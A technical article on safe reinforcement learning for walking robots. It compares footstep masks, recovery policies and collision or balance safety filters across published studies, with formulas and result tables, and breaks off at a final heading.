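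Cost limits handle rare but severe failures poorly, even in simulation. Suppose a robot falls onto a bystander once in 10,000 episodes. If each fall has a cost of 1, the expected cost is far below a limit of 0.01, so the limit does nothing to prevent falls. Raising the cost to 1,000 per fall brings the expected cost to 0.1, but a batch of 1,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of containing a fall. In most batches the measured cost is zero and the multiplier drops, until a single accident sends it up sharply. A mask can rule out the actions that lead to a fall without any falls in the training data, provided that somebody foresaw the accident.

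To certify by testing alone that a robot falls in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes, with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 3,000 episodes in a row without a fall. At ten seconds each, that takes a little over eight hours. For one in a million, it takes almost a year of continuous walking. Retraining changes the policy, so the tests have to start again. The proof behind a mask holds for every policy that chooses from the permitted actions, so retraining doesn't affect it. The engineer still has to gather evidence that the model matches the robot, which may be just as much work the first time.

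An engineer can also combine a mask with cost limits. In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a spacecraft chooses the order in which to visit several viewpoints. A mask removes every viewpoint that it can't reach with its remaining fuel, because that is simple to calculate. The risk of entering a forbidden zone depends on uncertain motion, so a Lagrangian multiplier keeps it within a set limit. The mask isn't exact, because actual fuel use typically differs from the plan by a few percent. A manoeuvre that needs the last of the fuel could pass the check and still run short, unless the designer keeps a reserve of at least that size. A walking robot could similarly use a mask to avoid lifting a leg that supports it, and cost limits on slipping and hard footfalls.

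## How are unsafe footsteps and skills ruled out in learned walking?

Footsteps suit masking because there are few to choose from, and a program can check many of them against a map of the ground. A depth camera can detect a hole before the robot steps into it. The low-level controller that places the foot is often a *model predictive controller*, which uses a model of the robot to plan its movements a fraction of a second ahead and replans as it moves.

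A safe step requires balance as well as good ground, because a robot can lose its balance even on a flat floor. Thing's mask in 1997 checked balance but not the floor. Most newer footstep masks check the ground and leave balance to the controller and the learned policy.

### From a height map to allowed footholds

Acosta and Posa (2025), in *Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control for Underactuated Bipedal Walking on Rough Terrain*, built a mask of this kind for Cassie, a two-legged robot with narrow, blade-shaped feet that has to keep stepping to stay upright. Their planner solves an optimisation problem at each decision instead of learning, but a learned planner could use the same mask.

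The program first combines the camera's measurements into a height map of the surrounding 3 by 3 metres, divided into 3 cm cells. It then gives each cell two scores between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). The slope score is the squared cosine of the slope angle, which is 1 on level ground and 0.5 at 45 degrees. The edge score compares the cell's height with the heights around it. A cell that is lower than its surroundings loses points, because it probably lies at the foot of a step, where Cassie could trip. A cell at the top of the step loses none. The cell passes if

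$$\sqrt{c_{\text{slope}}\,c_{\text{edge}}} + 0.6\,S_{\text{previous}} > 0.7$$

where $S_{\text{previous}}$ is 1 if the cell was safe in the previous map and 0 otherwise. Finally, the program removes a margin around the unsafe areas to allow for the length of the foot and for errors in where it lands.

Acosta and Posa give the steepest permitted slope as about 33 degrees, where the slope score falls to 0.7. But the square root in their formula raises the score, so a new cell with no edge nearby would pass at up to about 46 degrees.

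The bonus of 0.6 keeps cells from flickering between safe and unsafe as the map shifts. This flickering had destabilised an earlier version of the planner. But the bonus also lets a cell that has already passed stay in the mask with a score just over 0.1. With this setting, the mask missed all three 15 cm foam cubes that the researchers threw in front of the robot. It caught all three with a bonus of 0.4 or less, and Acosta and Posa suggest 0.3 to 0.4 for places where things move.

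The planner divides the permitted ground into convex polygons, picks one for each upcoming footstep, and chooses a position inside it. Stolz and colleagues suggested combining discrete and continuous choices in the same way when a safe set consists of separate pieces. The planner's calculation usually took about 2 milliseconds. The physical Cassie robot walked up and down brick steps, over a curb and up a grassy slope.

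The margin makes some passable terrain unusable. In simulation, Cassie could walk along a 23 cm wide beam and climb stairs 27 cm deep when the planner knew the terrain exactly. With the mask computed from a simulated camera, the beam had to be 35 cm wide and the stairs 40 cm deep.

A mask that is too strict can also make Cassie fall. At first, the program marked ground as unsafe if the camera hadn't seen it, and the real robot fell when its operator steered it towards unmapped areas. The program now fills gaps in the map by extending the terrain around them. Acosta and Posa conclude that permitting a doubtful foothold is often safer for Cassie than forbidding it. Forbidding it would have been safer for Thing, which could wait in any stable stance.

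The map can also be wrong or incomplete. In one failure, dried leaves had filled the space below a step, so the program classified the edge as safe. The most serious problem was slipping, after which Cassie usually fell immediately. A height map doesn't show friction, so this mask can't exclude a smooth, level patch of ice.

### Other ways to restrict footsteps

*TACOS* (2026), a planner that runs on the four-legged robot ANYmal, considers a cell of ground only if the camera has observed it, the leg can reach it, and it is within 25 cm of the foothold that a regular gait would use. With 4 cm cells, this leaves at most about 120 candidates. The planner then ranks them by the highest instability that a learned model estimates anywhere under the foot. ANYmal's usual controller accepts only body speeds, so the researchers replaced it with one that accepts footholds.

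In *Perceptive Variable-Timing Footstep Planning for Humanoid Locomotion on Disconnected Footholds*, Xiang, Pant and Hereid (2026) widen the margin at a foothold's edge where the height measurements are less certain, so the robot can step closer to the edge of well-measured ground. They tested this planner, which doesn't learn either, on the humanoid Digit as it walked over separated plates.

*STRIDER* (2026) describes a foothold filter for a learned humanoid controller. The filter samples the height at nine points around each candidate foothold and rejects rough patches, cliffs and unreachable heights before the policy receives the target. It accepts level and steadily sloping patches.

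*Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for balance as well as obstacles. Its planner requires each plan to keep the robot *capturable*, meaning that it can still stop without falling. The method also guarantees that if a valid plan exists now, another will exist at the next decision, as the control invariant set does for the braking robot. When a door that the planner had treated as open turned out to be closed, a simulated Digit robot switched to stepping in place. The guarantee applies to a simplified model of the robot as an inverted pendulum, so it doesn't cover everything that Digit's legs and motors might do.

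### CADENCE: wait, or move one leg

Sullivan, Selvaraj and Agheli (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained a footstep planner for a simulated Unitree Go1 with a mask built into its list of actions. The robot has to cross level ground with holes in it. Every 40 milliseconds, the planner either waits or starts a step with one leg:

1. For each leg that may move, the program lays a grid of 1 cm cells over the ground, reaching 18 cm from the hip in each direction.
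2. It removes the holes and a 2 cm margin around them.
3. It picks 16 of the remaining cells. One is the safe cell closest to where a regular stride would land, and the others spread over the rest of the safe area. If fewer than 16 cells are safe, it uses all of them and leaves the other places on the list empty.
4. A neural network scores each foothold and the option of waiting, and the planner applies a softmax to the available options.
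5. If the planner chooses a step, the network also sets how long the leg should swing, between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds.

The planner either moves one of four legs to one of that leg's 16 footholds or waits, so it has at most 65 choices. No more than two legs may be in the air at once. With one leg in the air, the planner has at most 49 choices, and with two, it can only wait.

The mask always permits waiting, so the list of allowed actions is never empty. But waiting isn't guaranteed to be safe, and the mask doesn't check whether the feet on the ground can support the body. The policy has to learn which steps keep the robot balanced by receiving large penalties for failure, so a robot learning this way on real hardware would still fall.

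Training the policy with PPO on 1,024 simulated robots took about four hours on one graphics card. The reward also encouraged the robot to follow the commanded speed and included a small penalty per step, but it didn't prescribe a gait. Under one trained policy that Sullivan and colleagues analysed, the robot stepped at irregular intervals and in no fixed order. When two legs were in the air together, they were diagonally opposite 98% of the time, as in a trot.

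### Did the mask make the difference?

Sullivan and colleagues tested CADENCE with OCS2, a different controller from the one used in training. OCS2 came with two ready-made gaits, a trot and a slow walk that lifts one leg at a time, neither of which was tuned for the task. In each 20-second trial, the simulated robot had to stay up and cover at least half the distance expected at its commanded speed of 0.1 or 0.2 metres per second. The result for each version of CADENCE in the table is an average over five training runs, with 600 trials per run.

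| | Success in all trials | Success with 49% holes |
|---|---|---|
| CADENCE | 85.1% | 72.9% |
| Stock trot | 67.8% | 43.0% |
| Stock walk | 65.5% | 40.0% |
| CADENCE, two legs only as diagonal pairs | 82.9% | 69.6% |
| CADENCE, retrained to move one leg at a time | 39.6% | 35.6% |

CADENCE's advantage grew as the holes became denser. On the easiest combination of terrain and speed, the stock walk did slightly better, at 94% to CADENCE's 93%. The pattern fits the planner's design, since a fixed gait may require a leg to step when it has no safe foothold within reach, while CADENCE can wait or move another leg.

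The results don't show how much the mask contributed. The stock gaits also chose their footholds from areas that a program had marked as walkable, so both methods had restricted footholds. Sullivan and colleagues tested several reduced versions of CADENCE but none without the mask. To measure its effect, they would have to train the same planner with the holes included among its choices. All the tests took place in simulation, on level ground.

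The fourth row of the table gives some evidence of how much extra restrictions reduce success. Allowing two legs in the air only as diagonal pairs lowered success by 2.2 percentage points, and by 9.4 points in a separate test with a wider range of hole densities and a stricter definition of success. A rule that rarely matters on easy ground can therefore remove useful steps on harder ground. The much larger drop in the last row is harder to interpret because that version used a landing correction fitted to another policy's steps.

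### When the foot lands somewhere else

A footstep mask checks where the planner sends the foot, but the foot may land somewhere else. CADENCE's training controller set each swing's target relative to the moving hip, so the target moved forward with the robot. At 0.2 metres per second, the foot landed up to 3.9 cm beyond the commanded point, nearly twice the 2 cm margin. If the planner picked a foothold 2.5 cm from the edge of a hole, the foot could land 1.4 cm inside the hole, even though the mask had correctly classified the foothold as safe.

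Sullivan and colleagues reduce this error with an *inverse footstep model*, a small neural network that learns from recorded steps. Each recorded step contains a command $u$ and the point $o$ where the foot landed. The network $I$ learns to recover the command from the landing point by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u - I(\zeta, o)\|^2$$

where $\zeta$ contains the leg, the swing time and the robot's latest motion. When the planner later wants the foot to land at a certain point, the network supplies the command that should bring it there. If the foot usually lands 3 cm too far forward, for example, the command will be about 3 cm short.

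The new controller fixed each target in the world instead of relative to the hip, so it needed a different correction. The planner and its mask stayed the same in all four of these tests:

| Correction with the new controller | Success in all trials |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
| The training controller's correction | 5.5% |
| A constant shift for each leg | 60.0% |
| A model refitted on the new controller's steps | 85.1% |

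The old correction was worse than no correction, probably because it compensated for an overshoot that the new controller didn't have. Refitting the model required fewer than 20,000 recorded steps. On flat ground, the refitted model reduced the typical (root-mean-square) landing error from about 6 cm to about 2 cm.

That error is still as large as the margin. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, about 37% of the steps would miss by more than 2 cm. Most of these would still land on solid ground, because the chosen foothold may be far from a hole or the foot may miss in a harmless direction. But the mask can't be a hard constraint on where the feet land. Sullivan and colleagues also prove that their method would remove the error completely under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that neither of their fitted models meets those conditions.

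Widening the margin quickly shrinks the area where the mask allows a footstep. The test terrain consists of square tiles 12.5 cm wide. On a solid tile surrounded by holes, a 2 cm margin leaves a square 8.5 cm wide, or 46% of the tile. A 4 cm margin leaves 13%, and a 6 cm margin leaves less than 1%. On such ground, improving the controller's accuracy helps more than widening the margin.

Landing errors also caused failures in *QuadPiPS* (2025), which compared footstep planners for four-legged robots. On sparse stepping stones, one competing planner completed some trials, and in every failed trial the robot slipped off because it couldn't place its feet accurately enough.

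### Penalties for bad footholds

Many learned walking controllers leave unsafe footholds available and use the reward to discourage them. *BeamDojo* (2025) samples points on the soles of a humanoid's feet and deducts reward for each point that hangs over a gap while the foot touches the terrain. The penalty depends on where the foot actually lands, so it covers landing errors that a mask above the controller misses. But the robot has to misplace its feet during training to learn from the penalty.

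The learner can also trade accurate footsteps against other goals. *FastStair* (2026) rewarded a humanoid for landing near planned safe footholds on stairs, and gave this reward a high weight in the first stage of training. The final policy followed the commanded speed more closely but landed further from the planned footholds.

*Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (Kim, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned planner that used penalties with Acosta and Posa's mask-based planner on the same robot, Cassie. Kim and colleagues penalized steps on edges because, without the penalty, the robot stepped near the edges of stairs and often slipped. The better of their two learned planners climbed simulated stairs without falling in 88.5% to 95.5% of episodes, depending on friction, compared with 56% to 72.5% for the mask-based planner.

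This is weaker evidence for penalties than it appears. Hard collisions with the stairs accounted for a large share of the mask-based planner's failures, and a foothold mask doesn't control the foot's path through the air. The two planners also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the mask.

The learned planner did much worse on real stairs, climbing at most four before failing. Its footstep commands pushed the low-level controller into conditions where it followed them less accurately. On the real robot, the error in the swinging foot's forward position was 24% of the commanded value, compared with 20% for the mask-based planner. The choice of footsteps can therefore affect the landing error, so errors measured with one planner may not apply to another.

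### Choosing among whole gaits

A mask can also rule out whole skills. *VOCALoco* (Wu, Danesh and colleagues, 2025) gave ANYmal-D three separately trained policies, one each for walking on flat or slightly rough ground, climbing stairs and descending stairs. A program removes the policies likely to fail on the terrain ahead, then runs the remaining one expected to use the least energy.

The program uses two small neural networks for each policy. Both receive a map of the ground from 1 metre behind the robot to 2 metres ahead. One predicts *viability*, the probability that the policy will carry the robot 1.5 metres forward within four seconds without its body hitting anything. The other predicts the *cost of transport*, which is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance covered:

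$$c = \frac{\sum_t \tau_t^{\top}\dot q_t\,\Delta t}{m g d}$$

Here $\tau_t$ and $\dot q_t$ are the joint torques and speeds, $\Delta t$ is the time step, $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is gravity and $d$ is the distance.

Suppose the robot is approaching a staircase and the networks give these predictions:

| Policy | Viability | Cost of transport | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.60 | 0.4 | No |
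| Climb | 0.97 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Descend | 0.50 | 0.5 | No |

The robot climbs, although walking would use less energy. On flat ground, all three policies might pass, and the robot would walk because walking uses the least energy. If none passes, the robot stops. To pass, the walking policy needs a viability of at least 0.95, and the two stair policies need at least 0.925. The program makes 50 predictions per second and switches policies only after ten in a row agree, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

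Wu and colleagues trained the networks on the results of simulated attempts, with 100,000 examples for each. The policy is chosen by a fixed rule, so only the individual policies are learned through reinforcement learning. This let the researchers add policies for climbing tall obstacles and crossing gaps, each with its own two networks, without retraining the existing ones. In simulation, the robot then completed a course with a wall and a gap.

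VOCALoco was also compared with a single policy trained for rough terrain, using 100 simulated attempts at each step height. On stairs with 22.5 cm steps, VOCALoco either crashed less often or always reached its target, depending on the direction. On stairs with higher steps, it stopped when it predicted failure, while the single policy kept going and got stuck or crashed. The ability to stop clearly comes from the viability check, but the better results at 22.5 cm may come from the stair policies, which were themselves more robust than the single policy.

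The hardware test used an ANYmal-D on a staircase with three steps, each about 12 cm high. The robot switched from walking to climbing as it approached, returned to walking at the top, and used the descending policy on the way down. Wu and colleagues report no problems during the switches, which is good evidence that the predictions work with real camera data. However, they don't report a success rate, and the steps were much lower than those that caused problems in simulation.

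The viability thresholds also allow considerable risk if the robot stays near them. If it has a 92.5% chance of success on each 1.5-metre stretch and failures are independent, it would complete 15 metres only 46% of the time. Its chances should be far better on most ground. Raising the threshold would reduce the risk, but the robot would stop more often in front of stairs it could climb.

A robot climbing stairs often can't see the ground beyond the top step. To keep the networks from predicting failure there, the program fills the missing part of the map with the last visible height. This works if the stairs end in a level landing, but the program would also map a hidden drop as level ground, so the networks could classify walking as viable until the camera saw the edge.

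## How do recovery policies and safety filters protect walking robots?

A footstep mask can keep a robot's feet out of holes, but it doesn't prevent falls. CADENCE's planner still had to learn from simulated falls which steps kept the robot balanced. To prevent falls, a mask would have to remove every action that makes one unavoidable, and no published mask appears to do that for a fast-walking robot. The usual approach is to let the policy act and intervene only when the robot gets close to danger.

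### Why is a complete mask so hard to build?

A twelve-joint robot's state is too large to tabulate. It contains 36 numbers, and a table with only ten values for each would have $10^{36}$ entries. A formula such as a control barrier function would avoid the table, but *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) calls it exceptionally difficult to construct a valid one for a robot whose feet keep making and breaking contact. A simplified model makes the task easier, but an unmodelled contact can then break the safety guarantee.

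A walking robot also passes through moments when it will fall unless the next step is right. A model that Paredes and Hereid (2026) use in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* shows why. It treats the body as a weight that stays at height $H$ above the ground and tips over the standing foot like an upside-down pendulum. Suppose the body is moving sideways at speed $v$ when a foot lands a distance $u$ further out on that side. What happens next depends on the sign of

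$$E = \frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{g\,u^2}{2H}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If $E$ is negative, the body slows down and turns back before it gets above the foot, as in normal walking. If $E$ is positive, the body passes over the foot, and the robot has to cross its legs to catch itself.

With $H = 1$ metre and a sideways speed of 0.3 metres per second, a foot that lands 15 cm out gives $E = -0.07$, which is fine. If a push doubles the speed, the same foothold gives $E = +0.07$, and the foot has to land at least 19 cm out instead. If there is a hole there, the robot has no good step left, and waiting doesn't help because the body keeps moving. A mask would have had to allow for both the push and the hole at least one step earlier.

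### Taking over and handing back

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with two policies. The learner policy is used for the task, while the recovery policy is meant to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. Both output gait settings, such as how often the legs step, which a model predictive controller converts into torques.

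The recovery policy takes over when the robot enters the *trigger set*. These are states close to a fall from which the recovery policy should still be able to save the robot. For the simulated robot, a 24 kg Unitree Laikago, the set contains every state in which the body

- is lower than 40 cm or higher than 55 cm,
- leans more than about 15 degrees in any direction,
- moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second, or
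- rolls sideways faster than about 29 degrees per second.

The researchers based the first version of the limits on a calculation of when a robot can still catch itself with a step. They then adjusted the limits on a real robot, a smaller Unitree A1, while it took random actions.

Deciding when the learner should get control back is harder. Suppose the recovery policy has reduced the robot's lean from 16 to 14 degrees. That is outside the trigger set, but if the learner's next actions would roll the body at 17 degrees per second, the robot would be back in the set within 0.06 seconds. Control could then keep switching between the two policies, which slows learning and keeps the robot near a fall.

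Yang and colleagues prevent this with a short look-ahead. They use a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid body pushed by forces at its feet. Its state has 12 numbers, for the body's position, orientation and motion, and it predicts the next state with a linear equation:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = A\,s_t + B\,a_t$$

At each step the program works as follows:

1. If the robot is in the trigger set, the recovery policy acts.
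2. If the recovery policy acted at the previous step, the program predicts the next $w$ states under the learner's actions. The recovery policy keeps control if any of them lies in the trigger set.
3. Otherwise, the learner acts.

Most simulations used $w = 10$, which covers 0.16 seconds. In the example, the model would predict a lean of nearly 17 degrees at the end of that period, so the recovery policy would keep control.

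The learner records the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy replaced it, and loses 1 point of reward for every step on which the recovery policy acts. This penalty encourages it to stay out of the trigger set.

### A risk estimate learned from accidents

This design builds on Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), who in *Recovery RL* also pair a task policy with a recovery policy but decide between them without a model of the robot. A neural network estimates the risk of each proposed action:

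$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the robot is already violating a constraint and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes later accidents count for less. The recovery policy takes over if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.3, it would take over if an accident were certain to happen within 11 steps, since $0.9^{11}$ is about 0.31. It would also take over for a 50% chance of an accident three steps away.

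The network first learns from recorded data that includes accidents, and keeps learning while the robot practises. It can work directly from camera images, for which nobody could write down limits like those on the Laikago's lean. But someone has to collect data on accidents, and the network's estimates aren't guaranteed to be right in situations the data didn't cover.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on navigation and robot arms, not on walking. It achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as many on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

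### Fewer falls, but still hundreds

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tasks: walking using little energy, walking with the left and right feet almost in line (the "catwalk"), balancing on two diagonally opposite legs, and pacing, which means moving both legs on the same side together. They also tested a plain learner, a learner with a penalty for falling, and a method with a cost limit.

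On average, the new method led to 48.6% fewer falls in simulation than the competing methods, with similar or better rewards. The robot still fell in about 2.5% of its training attempts on the catwalk, 7% on two-leg balance and 9.5% on pacing. Pacing had the highest rate partly because the recovery policy uses a different gait, so the robot wobbled when control switched between policies.

The catwalk results show how much the look-ahead contributed:

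| | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.08 seconds | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.24 seconds | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Without the look-ahead, the robot fell about as often as with Recovery RL, given the spread between runs. The longest look-ahead prevented almost two thirds of those falls and reduced the reward only slightly. A stricter trigger set was a worse trade-off. Halving the limits on sideways speed and rolling, with the look-ahead at 0.16 seconds, reduced falls from 335 to 275 but lowered the reward from 1,575 to 677.

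The comparison is less conclusive about learned risk estimates in general. Yang and colleagues trained Recovery RL's network on data from a policy meant to cause as many falls as possible, and they blame this for the network's excessive caution. Data from more ordinary walking might have produced a better estimate.

### Less than five falls in 115 minutes

The real A1 robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes, always while balancing on two legs. It learned the energy-saving gait in 45 minutes and the catwalk in 29, both from scratch and without falling. The energy-saving gait used 34% less energy than the robot's normal trot, and the catwalk brought its feet 41% closer together. For two-leg balance, the researchers first trained the policy in simulation. After 28 more minutes on the real A1, the robot managed up to four jumps in a row instead of two.

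The recovery policy was needed less as the learner improved. With the energy-saving gait, its share of the steps fell from 20% to almost zero. In two-leg balance, its share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so it was still in control most of the time and the learner had few chances to act.

The tests on the real robot left out two parts of the method. The look-ahead took too long to compute, so the researchers switched it off and let the recovery policy act for one second at a time. They also replaced the learned recovery policy with a model predictive controller tuned in simulation, which worked better on the hardware. The results are therefore good evidence for a well-chosen trigger set and a reliable backup controller, but they don't test the component that prevented the most falls in simulation.

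Even 74 minutes without a fall would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with one fall every 25 minutes. That is still far better than the alternatives without a recovery policy, which fell before completing the ten attempts needed for a single update.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a wrong model can worsen how well the robot follows a safe path. The proof assumes that the robot's true motion follows a linear equation, and the limit doesn't cover the number of falls. They acknowledge that the recovery policy sometimes fails to save the robot.

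### Steering a walking robot like a car

A robot that stays upright can still walk into a wall. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, designed a safety filter against collisions that works with any controller that accepts a forward speed and a turning rate. They leave balance to that controller and describe the robot as if it were a car:

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta + d_x, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta + d_y, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega + d_\theta$$

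Here $x$ and $y$ are the robot's position, $\theta$ is its heading, $v$ and $\omega$ are the commands, and the terms marked $d$ are disturbances, which represent everything the model leaves out, such as a slipping foot.

Three state numbers are few enough for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which calculates a value for each state:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{commands}}\ \min_{\text{disturbances}}\ \min_{t}\ \ell(s_t)$$

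where $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. In words, $V$ is the smallest distance the robot would come to if it steered as well as possible while the disturbances pushed it in the worst possible way. If $V$ is positive, the robot can still avoid a collision.

The calculation is too slow to repeat whenever the robot detects a new obstacle, so Lin and colleagues ran it for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles and trained a neural network to predict the result from a laser scan. On separate examples, the network overestimated the distance by more than 0.49 metres in at most 1% of cases, so the filter intervenes once the predicted distance drops to 0.49 metres. It then searches for the nearest command that keeps $V$ from falling further.

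The filter also estimates how large the disturbances are by comparing the robot's position with the one the car model predicted two seconds earlier. If the two are half a metre apart, the estimated average disturbance is 0.25 metres per second. On a slippery floor this estimate rises, so the filter steps in earlier.

The researchers tested five controllers on a real Unitree Go1 in a maze, each with ten runs on a normal floor and ten with an oily tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. Added together, the results were:

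| | Successes, normal floor | Collisions, normal floor | Successes, slippery floor | Collisions, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 19 of 50 | 31 | 2 of 50 | 48 |
| With the filter | 47 of 50 | 1 | 40 of 50 | 9 |

Two of the five controllers headed for the goal without checking for obstacles, which makes the gap larger. But the filter also helped the controllers that did avoid obstacles, and the slippery floor tested it under conditions the car model doesn't describe.

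The car model would never hit anything if the network's values were exact, the disturbances stayed within the estimated limit, and the robot started in a safe state. None of these conditions is certain on a real robot. The 1% error rate applies to simulated examples like those used in training, and the robot may start sliding before the disturbance estimate adjusts. The model doesn't include height or tilt, so the guarantee doesn't cover falls.

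### Filters trained for one robot's habits

In *Agile But Safe*, a recovery policy takes over when a network predicts that the robot is about to collide under its fast policy. The recovery policy then follows a command chosen to reduce the danger. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers have to retrain this safeguard whenever they change the fast policy, and that its assurances hold only for conditions like those in training.

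In their own simulated comparison using that fast policy, the robot succeeded in 80% of runs with the original safeguard and 91% with the new one. On the real slippery floor, it succeeded in 2 out of 10 runs with the original and 8 out of 10 with the new one. However, the new safeguard slowed the robot in simulation, from an average of 2.03 metres per second to 1.22.

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *REASAN*, train the filter itself with reinforcement learning. It takes a velocity command and the distances to surrounding obstacles, and outputs a new command. The reward encourages it to follow the original command and deducts 100 for each body part that hits something. They call this policy a safety shield, but they did not derive it from a formal specification, so it does not guarantee safety.

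In a simulated area crowded with fixed and moving obstacles, a robot with this filter succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 47% for a single policy trained to do everything. A real Unitree Go2 then avoided obstacles and people for almost 14 minutes without a collision, using the filter together with a learned navigation policy in three of the four tests. However, the 18% failure rate in simulation suggests that longer or more crowded tests would have produced some collisions. The robot couldn't detect obstacles 30 cm high or lower, and it fell when the researchers quickly moved a small box over it from behind.

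### Moving the footsteps instead

A car can only drive around a cable on the floor, but a legged robot can step over it. Shirwatkar and colleagues use this by adjusting where the feet land. Their Unitree Go2 has a learned policy that accepts a target position for each foot and works out the joint movements. A foothold mask could remove targets on top of an object, but it wouldn't notice if a knee hit a box on the way. Shield-Loco therefore simulates the whole robot:

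1. The program simulates the next five footsteps with the learned policy in control. If nothing goes wrong, the robot carries them out.
2. If the simulation predicts a collision or a foot too close to an obstacle, the program creates 512 random variations of the plan and moves any target that lies in an obstacle to free ground.
3. It simulates every variation and gives it a score $S$, which combines the walking reward with penalties for feet near obstacles and a very large penalty for any collision.
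4. It averages the plans, giving plan $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda S_k}$, and repeats the search from the result. After three rounds, it sends the first target to the policy.

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and three plans that score 10, 9 and −90, the average is 73% the first plan, 27% the second and almost none of the third. Averaging a plan that passes an object on the left with one that passes it on the right could put the foot on top of the object, so the program again moves the final targets to free ground.

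The penalties use the simulated position of each foot rather than its target, so they account for the kind of landing error that made CADENCE's robot step into holes, as long as the simulation reproduces that error.

The search takes about a quarter of a second, so it runs in the background while the policy continues to control the joints 50 times per second. The delay has a surprising effect. These are the results for the most elaborate version of the search:

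| Rounds of search | Time | Planned violations | Time steps touching an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

More computation improved the plans but increased the number of actual contacts, because the robot had already moved by the time each plan was ready.

Two competing filters, which modeled the robot much as Lin and colleagues do, allowed more contact with obstacles and changed the planned footsteps more. This supports using a full simulation in dense clutter, where stepping over obstacles matters. But even at the best settings, the robot still touched obstacles for about 30 time steps per attempt. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute most of this contact to legs that touched something while swinging forward and to extra steps that the policy took on its own.

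The physical Go2 completed all its runs past small objects, a large box and some poles. It needed a cable to an external computer, and the program was given the shape and position of every obstacle in advance. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety. Safety depends on how well the simulator matches the robot and on whether the search finds a safe plan.

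### Checking the next footfall

Paredes and Hereid use the pendulum model to keep the humanoid Digit from crossing its legs. The model predicts the robot's state just before the next foot lands, given where the robot puts its foot now. This lets the program check a step before the robot takes it.

They write each safety rule as a control barrier function $B$ that must stay at or above zero. Since the robot only chooses a foothold once per step, the condition compares one footfall with the next:

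$$B_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_k$$

One rule keeps the feet at least 8 cm apart sideways. If they are now 18 cm apart, $B_k$ is 10 cm. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the next value must be at least 6 cm, so the feet must land at least 14 cm apart. Other rules prevent the robot from overreaching and keep $E$ below a limit so that the body doesn't pass sideways over the foot.

During training, the learner loses reward for every step that the model predicts will break the condition. When the robot is in use, a filter moves the chosen foothold to the nearest one that meets the condition. In each direction the permitted footholds form at most two intervals, so the filter needs only a few comparisons.

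In a simulated test, Digit walked on flat ground at up to 1.2 metres per second while a force of 300 newtons pushed it both forwards and sideways for 0.4 seconds, every three seconds. Paredes and Hereid added up how far the feet came inside the 8 cm limit and set the worst policy's total to 1:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task only | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Trained with the safety penalty as well | 0.13 | 0 |

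The penalty alone helped more than the filter alone. This makes sense because the filter only corrects the command, and the low-level controller doesn't place the foot exactly where commanded. A policy trained with the penalty already commands wider steps, which leaves room for such errors. With both safeguards, however, Digit swayed more from side to side and took longer to settle after a push.

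The result comes from one simulated trial, so it doesn't establish a violation rate of zero. The mathematics guarantees only that the pendulum stays in the safe set if it starts there and every step meets the condition. Unlike the model, the real robot changes height, has legs with mass, and doesn't always take exactly 0.35 seconds per step.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) also combine a barrier-function filter with a safety reward during training, but they switch the filter off afterwards. They argue that because a humanoid has little spare computing power and noisy sensors, teaching the policy to be safe is better than having to keep correcting it. They report that a real Unitree G1 avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

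Their theorem covers a point that moves exactly at the commanded velocity. If $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $\alpha$ sets how fast the point may approach danger, then

$$h(q_k) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\,h(q_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

The barrier function $h$ may therefore shrink by a fixed share at each step. The last term is the error from moving in steps rather than continuously, and it disappears as the steps become shorter. The theorem applies while a safe controller chooses the velocity, so it does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe with the filter off. Digit's results suggest that such a policy can be much safer than an ordinary one but still benefit from a filter. Digit's filter was also so simple to compute that saving computing time would be a weak reason to remove it.

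### Why nobody can certify a walking robot yet

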